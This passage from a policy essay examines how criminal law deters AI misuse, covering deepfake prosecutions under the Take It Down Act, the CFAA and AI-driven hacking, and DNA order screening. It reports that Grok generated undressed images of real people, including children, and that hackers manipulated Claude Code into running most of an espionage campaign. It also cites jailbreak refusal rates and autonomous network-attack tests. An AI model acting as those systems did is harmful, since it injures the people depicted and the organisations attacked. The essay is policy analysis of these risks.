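Three months later one of her colleagues began to receive the images. The police warned Strahler to stop, but the messages continued. The police examined his phone and found evidence that he had targeted two other former girlfriends. The local police referred the case to the FBI, and federal prosecutors charged him on 23 June 2025 (the date given by the broadcaster A&E).

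Strahler had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He made more than 700 images, some with the faces of boys from his community, and posted them to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on the phone. Beck infers from the number of models that Strahler looked for ones made for sexual content, since the leading AI companies offer far fewer models. If so, better safeguards at those companies would have done little to stop him.

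Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026. A federal judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as WHIO-TV, a local station, reported.

Most of that 15-year sentence cannot have come from the Take It Down Act. Beck lists four charges: one for publishing digital forgeries, two for cyberstalking and one for producing the images of children. The forgery charge concerned adults, so it carried at most two years, and the other three must account for at least 13. If the judge let the terms run at the same time, the Act may have added nothing to the total.

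Other courts have imposed similar sentences without the Act. The same prosecutors' office secured a 14-year sentence for a man who distributed child pornography and used AI to make more of it from pictures of real children, according to the Justice Department's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison for using AI*. In Iowa, a 20-year-old who had used AI to make sexual images of children was sentenced to 15 years for receiving child pornography and 11 counts of cyberstalking, according to the Justice Department's *Montezuma Man Sentenced to 15 Years in Federal Prison* (2026).

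Strahler's campaign had been running for about five months when the Act became law, and the US Constitution bars Congress from punishing conduct that was legal at the time. The Act could therefore cover only forgeries he published in the last few weeks before his arrest.

After the sentencing, the federal prosecutor for southern Ohio called it a warning that this conduct will lead to significant prison time. That is accurate for someone who also stalks his victims or makes sexual images of children, but someone who publishes one forgery of an adult and commits no other crime faces at most two years.

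Strahler's conviction shows that prosecutors can use the Act, but it is poor evidence that the Act deters anyone, since he had already ignored an arrest, a protection order and a police warning, and his campaign ended only with his federal arrest. *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, the Act's sponsor in the House of Representatives, goes further and says the conviction "proves the TAKE IT DOWN Act is working".

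### Three defendants and millions of views

By July 2026, Beck knew of three federal defendants under the Act, including Strahler. Federal agents had arrested the other two in May, and Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) describes them as apparently unconnected.

One defendant, a 51-year-old from New Jersey, is accused of posting AI-made sexual images of politicians, actresses and musicians. His page on an adult website had at least 2.1 million visits. The FBI identified him by connecting his profile picture to his driving licence records. The other, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women. Prosecutors say that he made some of the images from graduation pictures in a high school yearbook and told viewers that they showed real people he knew.

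Three defendants in 14 months is very few. Even if only 300 people in the country published such images, the chance of a federal charge would be 1%. If every defendant were then convicted and served the full two years for one offence, the expected punishment would be about a week in prison. The real risk is somewhat higher, because almost every state had passed at least one deepfake law before Congress acted, and state prosecutors bring their own cases. But someone who posts a few images of a classmate under a false name has little reason to expect an FBI investigation. Beck thinks the Act is useful against the most prolific offenders but doubts that it will prevent these isolated cases.

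Seizing websites lets prosecutors act on many images at once. In June 2026 the US government seized two sites with fake nude pictures of famous women, after a tip from the Italian authorities. A senior official said that closing one of them, CFAKE.com, had stopped it from publishing forgeries (Justice Department, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries*). In September the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 more sites, which together had sexual images of 1,200 people (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). In October the FBI and the French authorities closed another two sites and arrested a 25-year-old Frenchman they suspect of running them (Johnson, 2026, *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites*).

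That makes 16 sites in about four months. The French police had also arrested a man in Nice over the sites seized in June, so offenders abroad can be arrested when their own government cooperates. They might escape arrest in a country that sheltered them, but US authorities could still seize a site's address if it was registered in the United States. The owner of a seized site may be able to reopen it at another address.

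### Grok

The law works less well when a large company's own product makes the images. Users of the social network X can give instructions to Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, in public replies to other people's posts. Around the start of 2026, many asked it to undress the people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it did, including with pictures of children. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt recounts that Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of an actor in a bikini. After the press pointed out that some of the images might be illegal, Musk announced that people who used Grok in this way would "suffer consequences".

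Police have arrested several people for making child sexual abuse material with Grok, in some cases because X reported them to the national clearing house for such material. Such reports are possible because the company hosts Grok and can keep a record of requests. Nobody had a comparable record of what Strahler did with more than 100 models.

The Take It Down Act is poorly suited to the Grok episode. Its definition of an intimate image covers nudity and sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini is probably lawful under the Act, even if she finds it humiliating. If a picture does meet the definition, a court may have to decide whether the user who requested it or the company whose chatbot posted it "knowingly published" it. The 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove a picture starts only after the victim has found and reported it, and her friends and colleagues may have seen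 it by then.

The company, by contrast, can change what Grok will produce for every user at once. People have sued xAI, arguing that it should be liable for the images, and those lawsuits will partly determine whether the law gives the company enough reason to make that change. In July 2026, xAI sued a user who had been arrested for exploiting minors. That month, Beck found that users still frequently asked Grok for inappropriate versions of women's pictures.

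### Banning the tools

Some officials now want to stop people from getting "nudify" tools at all. A ban of this kind is an upstream control.

The FTC has told 12 websites to stop offering such tools and has threatened them with the same penalties that apply to platforms, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. The Act does not ban the tools themselves, so it is unclear how far the agency could go against a site that makes images for its customers but does not publish them. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 nudify apps from their app stores. The two stores are a convenient chokepoint for phone apps, but they do not control models that people use through a web browser, as Strahler often did.

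Minnesota has passed a law that bans nudification technology. In July xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. Masnick thinks people should shun both the apps and Musk, but he considers the law far too broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

How much lawful use a ban would prevent depends on which tools it covers. DeepNude and similar apps have almost no legitimate uses, but general image editors have many and may be able to make the same images. Offenders can switch to general editors if a ban exempts them, while a ban that includes them restricts photographers, film-makers and advertisers because of what a minority of users do. Neither version would remove open-weight image models that people have already downloaded from their computers.

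### Crimes that victims can report

The police caught Strahler because a victim complained and she knew him. She could complain because the harassment was aimed at her and she saw it as soon as it began. The police arrested him at the start of 2025 and warned him in the spring, but he was still committing the same crimes in June, and by then they had thousands of files as evidence. The two men arrested in May 2026 had also built up large public collections, which made them much easier to investigate.

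A person who uses AI to help make a biological weapon does not have to contact his victims beforehand, and may need to succeed only once. If the police learn of the plan only after victims reach the hospital, they cannot issue a warning and try again a few months later. The Take It Down Act can at least limit the harm from intimate images by getting a picture removed or a website closed, and a court must order the offender to compensate his victims. Someone whose colleagues have already seen the pictures may find this a poor remedy, but there would be no equivalent after an attack with mass casualties.

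## Computer-crime law and AI-assisted hacking

Unlike Strahler's victims, a hacked company may take months to notice the crime, and the intruder may live on another continent. Congress first made hacking a federal crime in 1984, so the United States has four decades of experience with a use-based rule against offenders who are hard to identify and reach.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

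The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It has seven offences, which Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, sets out for Congress with their maximum prison terms:

| Offence | First conviction | After an earlier CFAA conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining national security information and sharing or keeping it | 10 years | 20 years |
| Obtaining other information through unauthorised access | 1 or 5 years | 10 years |
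| Trespassing in a government computer | 1 year | 10 years |
| Fraud through unauthorised access | 5 years | 10 years |
| Damaging a computer | 1, 5 or 10 years | 10 or 20 years |
| Trafficking in passwords | 1 year | 10 years |
| Extortion by threats against a computer or its data | 5 years | 10 years |

The maximum sentence for damaging a computer depends on the hacker's intent and on the result. It rises, for example, if the victims lose at least $5,000 in a year or the attack threatens public health. A hacker who deliberately damages a computer and knowingly or recklessly kills someone by doing so can get life in prison. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum sentences as completed crimes, according to the statute's text on govinfo, the US government's publications site. The Act also applies to computers abroad if their use affects American commerce.

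The law applies whatever tools the hacker uses, so someone who tells an AI agent to hack a bank commits the same crime as someone who hacks it by hand. Ball recommends this kind of law on conduct, and Congress did not have to rewrite it when AI arrived. But it leaves three gaps that matter more as AI improves.

Every offence requires the defendant to have acted knowingly or intentionally. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, during security tests, AI models built by four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reached real systems. If nobody at those companies intended this, it is hard to see whom a prosecutor could charge.

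The Act is also weak against people who sell hacking tools. It forbids trafficking in passwords but does not mention botnets, networks of hijacked computers. Berris describes an undercover investigation that found a man selling access to thousands of infected machines. Prosecutors could not charge him because they could not tell whether he had hijacked the computers himself or was only reselling access. They have won guilty pleas from other sellers by charging conspiracy or attempt. Prosecutors might face the same difficulty with someone who sold AI hacking software and claimed not to know what buyers would do with it.

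Victims can sue a hacker under the Act, but they cannot use it to sue anyone for negligently designing software. That exclusion probably covers AI models. A victim seeking compensation from a developer would have to rely on other law, such as the tort claims that Weil favours.

### The chance of punishment

Americans filed 1,008,597 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up from 859,532 the year before, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). They reported losses of $20.877 billion, about twice the figure for 2022. An unknown number of victims never report the crime, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*.

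Most of the reported loss comes from fraud rather than hacking. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion, or 85%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. In IC3's list of the costliest crimes, data breaches account for $435 million and breaches of personal data for $1.3 billion, together about 8% of the loss.

The 2025 report was the centre's first with a section on AI. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 complaints involving AI, with nearly $893 million in losses. That is about $40,000 per complaint, almost double the average of $20,700 for all complaints. Victims can mention AI only if they recognise it, so the true number is probably higher.

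These totals do not show how many of the offenders went to prison. In 2018 the think tank Third Way estimated that about three in every 1,000 reported incidents led to an arrest. The estimate is too old to describe the present, and some arrests never lead to a conviction, but it gives a sense of scale. At that rate, the complaints of 2025 would have led to about 3,000 arrests. Even a 1% conviction rate would have required about 10,000 convictions.

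Becker's formula gives the rate of punishment needed to deter a crime. Suppose that a fraudster gains $20,700, the average reported loss, and would pay $100,000 to avoid each year in prison. The CFAA's five-year maximum for a first fraud is then equivalent to a $500,000 loss for him, so he will be deterred only if the chance of punishment is above 20,700 ÷ 500,000, or 4.1%. At 0.3%, the expected loss is only $1,500. Congress would need a 69-year term to deter him at that rate through longer sentences alone.

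A rate per complaint overstates the risk to hackers because so many crimes go unreported, but it understates the risk to those who commit many crimes. If each of 500 crimes carried an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, the police would have a 78% chance of catching the offender at least once. But the risks are not independent, since a hacker whose government protects him may be safe no matter how often he offends.

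A count of CFAA convictions alone would be too low, because prosecutors often charge hackers with wire fraud, which has its own statute. A rate based only on federal cases also leaves out state and foreign prosecutions, as well as seizures of money where nobody is arrested.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes a case in which the chance of punishment was close to zero. Hackers manipulated Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into helping them try to spy on about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important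 steps. The hackers got into a small number of the organisations.

Anthropic's staff noticed suspicious activity from the campaign on the company's service in September 2025. Over about ten days they traced and banned the accounts involved, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The account bans were the immediate sanction for an attempt to spy on about 30 organisations.

Criminal charges might not have added much, because a government that ordered the hacking has no reason to hand over the hackers. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over hacking in 2018, and four members of the Chinese army in 2020 over the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax. Charges like these let the United States assign blame publicly, and they make foreign travel risky for the people named.

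The 80–90% figure comes from Anthropic, which has the records but also sells the product. It measures how much of the work the AI did, so it does not show that the hackers would have failed without the AI. A state intelligence service can hire skilled people, so its main gain from AI may be that each of them can attack more targets.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The capability has risen quickly since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to test whether advanced models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, a small and weakly defended one called The Last Ones. The institute found that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps.

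On 1 December 2026 the institute published results for Zero Energy, a much harder network that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. As the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, its designers had deliberately planted a way in when they built The Last Ones, but not this time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs:

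| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The best run by GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of a high success rate, though a model with a 78% success rate would also succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

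The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public users. The network had automated defences, but no security staff were watching it or responding. Because of a configuration error, the models also started with more access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. Most real networks are larger and rely on cloud services, which this one lacked. The test therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to rob a company at a cost of $168.

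The result may also understate what the models can do, and the institute describes it as a lower bound. The models had no internet access, and the institute did not measure how much they could help a human hacker. A larger budget or human guidance might produce better results.

Earlier forecasts of AI hacking ability were too low. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could do reliably was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase each year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

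### Cheap attempts and slow investigations

Suppose real companies are so much harder to attack that only one attempt in 100 succeeds. At $168 per attempt, each success would cost $16,800 in computing, which is less than the average loss reported in a complaint to the FBI. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, paid hackers a ransom of more than $4 million, enough to fund over 23,000 attempts.

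A model running continuously at the median speed could make about 570 attempts in a year for around $96,000, and a hacker can run many copies at once. An investigator has to work out who was behind an intrusion, request records from companies in several countries and persuade a foreign government to make an arrest. Most of these steps depend on other people, so AI can't speed them up nearly as much as it can speed up hacking.

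If the police can secure only a fixed number of convictions, an increase in hacking weakens deterrence. Suppose a police force can secure 100 convictions a year for hacking. If there are 10,000 intrusions, each by a different person, the chance of punishment is 1%. If cheap AI raises the number to 100,000, the chance falls to 0.1%. By Becker's formula, the sanction would have to be ten times as severe to deter the same people. Some people deterred by a 1% risk will also start hacking at 0.1%, which lowers the chance further.

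This reasoning assumes that cheap AI creates new hackers. If the same number of hackers instead attack more targets, each of them leaves more evidence for the police, and each arrest prevents more crime.

Early evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In September 2026 it had not yet seen attacks rise in line with that year's record number of software fixes. On 24 November it reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and AI gave them no ability that a typical hacker lacked, but it made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. That fits existing hackers doing more better than it fits new people taking up hacking, though the agency's report does not include a count of offenders.

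### Arrests, seizures and extradition

Hackers whose home countries will not extradite them can sometimes be arrested when they travel. Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States, but Spanish police arrested the Russian hacker Peter Levashov while he was on holiday in Spain, which then extradited him. In 2018 he pleaded guilty to running botnets that stole personal information and spread spam and malicious software. A judge later sentenced him to time served and a period of supervision. The arrest removed a prolific offender, but other hackers could reasonably conclude from it that they should avoid travelling abroad.

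Seizing the proceeds can work when nobody can arrest the culprit. About a month after Colonial Pipeline paid its ransom, the Justice Department recovered Bitcoin worth $2.3 million, more than half the dollar amount of the ransom. In Becker's terms, a seizure reduces Y, the gain from the crime, without requiring a conviction. Financial sanctions can also reduce that gain by making it illegal for Americans to pay a named hacker or do business with him.

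Besides the ability to hack, criminal groups need servers, partners who launder the money and some way to spend it, and these measures exploit those needs. AI can replace some of the partners, but somebody still has to receive the ransom. Spies are harder to disrupt this way because they want information, and a court cannot seize every copy of a stolen file.

### The provider's records

Anthropic could follow the 2025 campaign across accounts because it hosts Claude and, like xAI with Grok, can keep a record of requests. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic labelled 37 separate actors, which suggests that a provider can often tell groups of offenders apart.

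The provider can also act before anyone is hurt. OpenAI refuses a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers risky, and monitors them across more of their conversations. In its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But each attempt also gives the company a chance to notice the user and close the account, so refusals and monitoring work better together than either would alone.

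This is an upstream control on access to the model, and it makes the criminal law easier to enforce. It mainly burdens security staff, who lose some help with legitimate work and may expose details of the systems they protect. OpenAI offers approved security professionals a version with fewer refusals, which reduces the burden on them but leaves a private company to decide who qualifies.

Criminals can avoid the records. The NCSC attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. A reseller's customers may all appear in the log as one account. Users of open-weight models don't appear in it, although these models are some months behind the best closed ones. Even a perfect log only helps to identify the offender. Anthropic was confident about who had attacked the 30 organisations, but nobody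 was imprisoned as a result.

### Fixing the software

AI also helps people defend computers. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Horne still expects that attacks may rise to an unprecedented level, because AI can find weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years.

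His colleague Dave Chismon argues that attackers have the advantage for now because they can use AI more freely than defenders. A hacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target computer, but a hospital could lose patients' records if it lets an agent rewrite its systems.

Better software protects against the people whom the CFAA cannot deter. A patch works equally well against a teenager, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service, and nobody has to identify the attacker first. But it protects only the computers that have it installed, and many of the attacks the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 succeeded because organisations had neglected basic precautions.

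## Biological weapons law and the screening of DNA orders

A company can install a software patch within days, but a vaccine against a new disease takes months to develop and longer to distribute. Protection against a biological attack therefore depends more on preventing it. Almost every government has outlawed biological weapons, and many also control the materials for making them.

### A ban without inspectors

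The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, counts 189 member states. They have promised never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The ban does not explicitly mention use, but according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the members declared in 1996 that use also violates the treaty.

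The treaty has no formal verification system. Members have agreed to exchange information to build confidence, but no inspectorate checks what they report. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992.

Diplomats spent much of the 1990s negotiating a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A new working group has been trying to strengthen the treaty since 2022. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6% of its final report's text by the second day of their August meeting. But the group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The group's last session begins on 7 December 2026 and lasts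 five days. Even if the group agrees on a report, the treaty's members still have to act on it at a conference in 2027.

Biological weapons have not become widespread in the past half-century, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' military drawbacks, such as the risk of infecting the army that uses them. These drawbacks matter less to a terrorist who is willing to infect anyone.

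### Possession as a crime

Both weapons conventions oblige their members to pass laws or otherwise restrict these weapons on their own territory, as Garcia (2004), in *Biological and Chemical Weapons*, explains. The main American law on biological weapons is section 175 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It applies long before anyone releases a pathogen:

- Developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon carries up to life in prison. So does an attempt, a threat or a conspiracy to do so.
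- Possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies carries up to ten years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner planned an attack.
- Under a neighbouring section, anyone who transfers certain dangerous pathogens to a person he has reason to believe is unregistered faces up to five years.

The ten-year offence helps prosecutors with the frequent problem of proving intent, since a would-be attacker rarely writes down his plans. The registration rule is already an upstream control, because it limits who may hold the material. Section 175 also punishes people who knowingly help a foreign state or an organisation to obtain a biological weapon, but this would not cover a developer whose AI model gave such help without the company's knowledge.

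These offences work only if somebody finds the material. A dangerous sample can fit in a pocket, and American border agents lack standard protocols for identifying the suspect biological material they seize, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

The anthrax letters of 2001 show how weak a safeguard punishment after the fact can be. They killed five people in the United States, where the main offence already carried a life sentence. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A later National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the case also shows that controls on materials can fail, because Ivins worked with anthrax lawfully.

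A contagious pathogen could do far more damage than those letters, and no court could reverse it. Shavell's conditions for regulating in advance are especially well met here, since no individual could pay for an epidemic and the victims might never learn who caused it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats better attribution, the ability to trace an attack to its source, as a form of deterrence. Better attribution might well deter a government that fears retaliation, but it would have much less effect on someone who expects to die or is content to be caught.

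### What the Japanese authorities could have noticed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, tried to make biological and chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. The attack eventually killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

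Japan's death penalty for murder did not deter the Aum sect. The police were preparing to raid the sect's premises, and its leaders hoped that an attack would disrupt the investigation, so the threat of arrest probably brought the attack forward. Japan executed thirteen members of the sect in 2018, 23 years after the attack on the trains.

The authorities had received several warnings. In June 1994 the sect released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people, but the police first suspected a local resident whose wife was among the injured. In July people living near one of Aum's compounds complained of noxious fumes. Later that year, forensic scientists found chemical traces of sarin production in soil from the area, and a national newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the Tokyo attack. The sect had also been buying large quantities of chemicals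 through companies it controlled.

Making sarin was not in itself a crime in Japan until parliament banned it in April 1995. An offence like section 175 would have given the police a clear reason to search the compound once they had the soil results. A duty on chemical suppliers to report unusual orders might have led the police there before the Matsumoto attack, though Aum's front companies would have made its purchases look more innocent.

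Aum's biological programme failed, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts. The standard study of the sect's weapons work, *Aum Shinrikyo* by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Danzig, a former US navy secretary, concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. He said a trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical agent, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). One sect cannot establish a general rule, but Aum failed despite having money, laboratories and several years. Much of the current argument about AI is about whether a model can supply the skill that Aum lacked.

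### Controls on chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, two years after the Tokyo attack. Unlike the biological treaty, it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It also lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those it uses on a large scale. Phosgene, for example, is in Schedule 3 because armies used it as a weapon in the First World War and factories now use it to make plastics. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 and loosest for Schedule 3, so that they burden industry less where lawful use is greater.

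The schedules include precursors, the ingredients for making a weapon. Exporting countries began coordinating their controls on precursors in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with imported materials. Anderljung and Hazell note that the export controls connected with the convention mostly restrict access to chemicals, rather than to information about how toxic they are or how to make them. This was sensible long before AI could generate such information, because a government can stop a shipment of chemicals more easily than it can keep a formula from spreading.

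Controls based on quantity work poorly for biology, because microbes multiply and a tiny sample may be enough. DNA suppliers can more usefully check the genetic sequence a customer orders.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A laboratory can order a gene by sending its nucleotide sequence, written as a string of letters, to a company that makes the DNA and ships it back. The company can compare the sequence with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff can ask who the customer is and why they need the DNA, then fill the order, refuse it or report it. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, need similar checks built in.

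Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that a virus's published sequence could be enough to recreate it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations wrote screening software for gene synthesis companies in the mid-2000s.

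Screening DNA orders is far more targeted than filtering fraudulent emails, because an order for part of a dangerous virus differs from an order for a harmless gene. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order the dangerous sequence, and customer checks are meant to allow that order. Judged by the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, screening is about as good as a restriction on a general technology can be.

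A voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage, however, because screening adds costs that careless competitors avoid. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to suppliers that screen, then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Because the rest would miss it, they also want to keep buyers from learning which suppliers are lax. A buyer who had to guess would face a 72% chance of being discovered on the first attempt, before anyone was harmed, which is far higher than the chance of arrest for a reported cybercrime.

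### Which screening rules are binding

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening orders for nucleic acids, meaning DNA and its chemical relative RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for research in the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

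- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with screening software or a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers' identities;
- report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

The policy will require new benchtop machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Under the new policy, NIST will test screeners and suppliers itself.

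Researchers who break the rule can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This may be a more credible threat to a university that depends on federal grants than prison is to a terrorist, because the university is easy to find and has a great deal to lose. The university will probably set its purchasing software to reject uncertified suppliers.

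But the policy takes effect in stages and won't be fully in force until October 2027. It also does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money, or suppliers that sell only to them. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* what several experts told the journal Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers anyway, but finds some of the policy's key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy leaves existing benchtop machines in use, since it encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST has the money to do so much work so quickly.

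Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the duty to screen to the private market. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for a legal requirement to screen DNA orders (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to do the screening, also signed the letter, though AI companies have an interest in a rule that puts the burden on another industry.

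Europe's written rules are no stricter. The British government's screening guidance of October 2024 was voluntary for suppliers and customers. The European Commission has included screening in its proposal for a biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, but the proposal won't bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. Suppliers with enough customers elsewhere could still ignore those rules.

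### How much AI adds

In 2021, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, did the MegaSyn work as a thought experiment for a Swiss conference on threats from new technology. They made none of the molecules that MegaSyn generated, so the toxicity of the new ones remains a prediction, and they did not test whether anyone could manufacture them. The experiment is often cited as proof that AI makes chemical weapons easy, but Aum's difficulties were in producing and delivering sarin, which was already deadly enough for its purposes.

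The evidence on practical skill is better. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

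The main test was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded, a difference far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. The researchers had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. The result isn't strong evidence that AI was useless either, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

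Other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. In an analysis of all the tasks together, which they added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit, though it does not rule out a slight disadvantage.

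The participants' experience supports Danzig's point about a feel for the work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or reagents, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

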